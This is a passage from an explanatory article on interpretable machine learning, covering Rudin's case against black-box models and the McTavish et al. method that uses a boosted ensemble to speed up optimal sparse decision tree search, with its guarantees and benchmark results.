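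On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar false positive and false negative rates. The short list also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three.

Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce because it doesn't require proof that no good interpretable model exists.

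### A black box that guides the search

McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2022), use a black-box model to find its own replacement. Rudin is one of the coauthors. Their tree learns from the true classes, and the black box, a boosted ensemble of shallow trees that vote with different weights, only speeds up the search. It supplies three guesses:

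1. **Thresholds.** The program considers only thresholds that the ensemble uses. It removes the least important one, retrains the ensemble and repeats until training accuracy drops.
2. **Depth.** The program adds a depth limit to the usual penalty per leaf. A formula gives a depth at which single trees are as flexible as the ensemble, such as 11 for ten trees of depth 3. This is a cautious upper limit, and the experiments mostly used 2 to 5.
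3. **Lower bounds.** For each group of cases, the program assumes that no subtree will make fewer errors than the ensemble does. It stops working on a group when it finds a subtree that does as well, counting the penalty.

The first guarantee concerns the thresholds. Let λ be the penalty per leaf, and let H be the number of leaves in any single tree that matches the reduced ensemble's answers on the training data. Then the optimal tree on the remaining thresholds satisfies

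error + λ × (its leaves) ≤ (error of the original ensemble) + λ × H

Suppose the ensemble's error is 30%, λ is 0.001 and H is 40. The right-hand side is then 0.34, so an optimal tree with ten leaves has an error of at most 33%. If H were 400, the right-hand side would be 0.70, which is too high to be useful. The guarantee applies only to training error, and only if the search finishes and its depth limit allows the matching tree.

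The second guarantee is that the guessed lower bounds raise the objective by at most the share of cases that the ensemble gets wrong and the optimal tree gets right. If there are 10 such cases in 1,000, the objective rises by at most 0.01. If there are none, the resulting tree is still optimal.

The guesses typically made the search 10 to 100 times faster. An earlier version of the paper with appendices, *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), gives results for GOSDT with a depth limit of 5. The table shows the effect of guessing thresholds alone, with a time limit of 30 minutes.

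| Dataset | Cases | Possible thresholds | Without guesses | Time with guesses | Test accuracy with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 134 | Out of time (65.7% accurate) | 35 seconds | 68.0% |
| Reoffending, Broward County | 1,954 | 588 | Out of memory | 2 seconds | 59.8% |
| Reoffending, Netherlands | 20,000 | 53,890 | Out of memory | 214 seconds | 71.4% |
| Loan defaults (FICO) | 10,459 | 1,917 | Out of memory | 48 seconds | 70.9% |
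| Takeaway coupons | 2,280 | 87 | Out of time (73.7%) | 119 seconds | 74.4% |
| Restaurant coupons | 2,653 | 87 | Out of time (75.2%) | 175 seconds | 75.7% |

McTavish and colleagues report that the resulting trees were about as accurate on new cases as a larger boosted ensemble, and sometimes more accurate. One COMPAS tree had seven leaves, took half a second to train with all three guesses, and was 68.9% accurate on its test cases. The method took about as long as the commercial version of OCT and tended to find smaller trees of similar accuracy.

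A poorly chosen ensemble can exclude good trees from the search, and a complicated one leaves too many thresholds to consider. On the FICO data, the search finished with an ensemble of 40 single-split trees but ran out of time or memory with each of three more complicated ensembles.

### Images and text

All of these datasets have features that mean something on their own, whereas the meaning of a pixel or a word depends on those around it. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a tree of depth 4 uses at most four of them to classify it. Moving the object slightly can change all four. In text, a split on whether the word "good" appears treats "good" and "not good" alike.

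A small tree that is far too inaccurate to replace a model is also too unfaithful to explain it as a surrogate. For example, if a network is 95% accurate and the best small tree is 55% accurate, the tree's fidelity can't exceed 60%, because higher agreement with the network would make the tree more than 55% accurate.

Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review, says, however, that many real problems are too complex for models that people can read directly. It cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can follow its reasoning.
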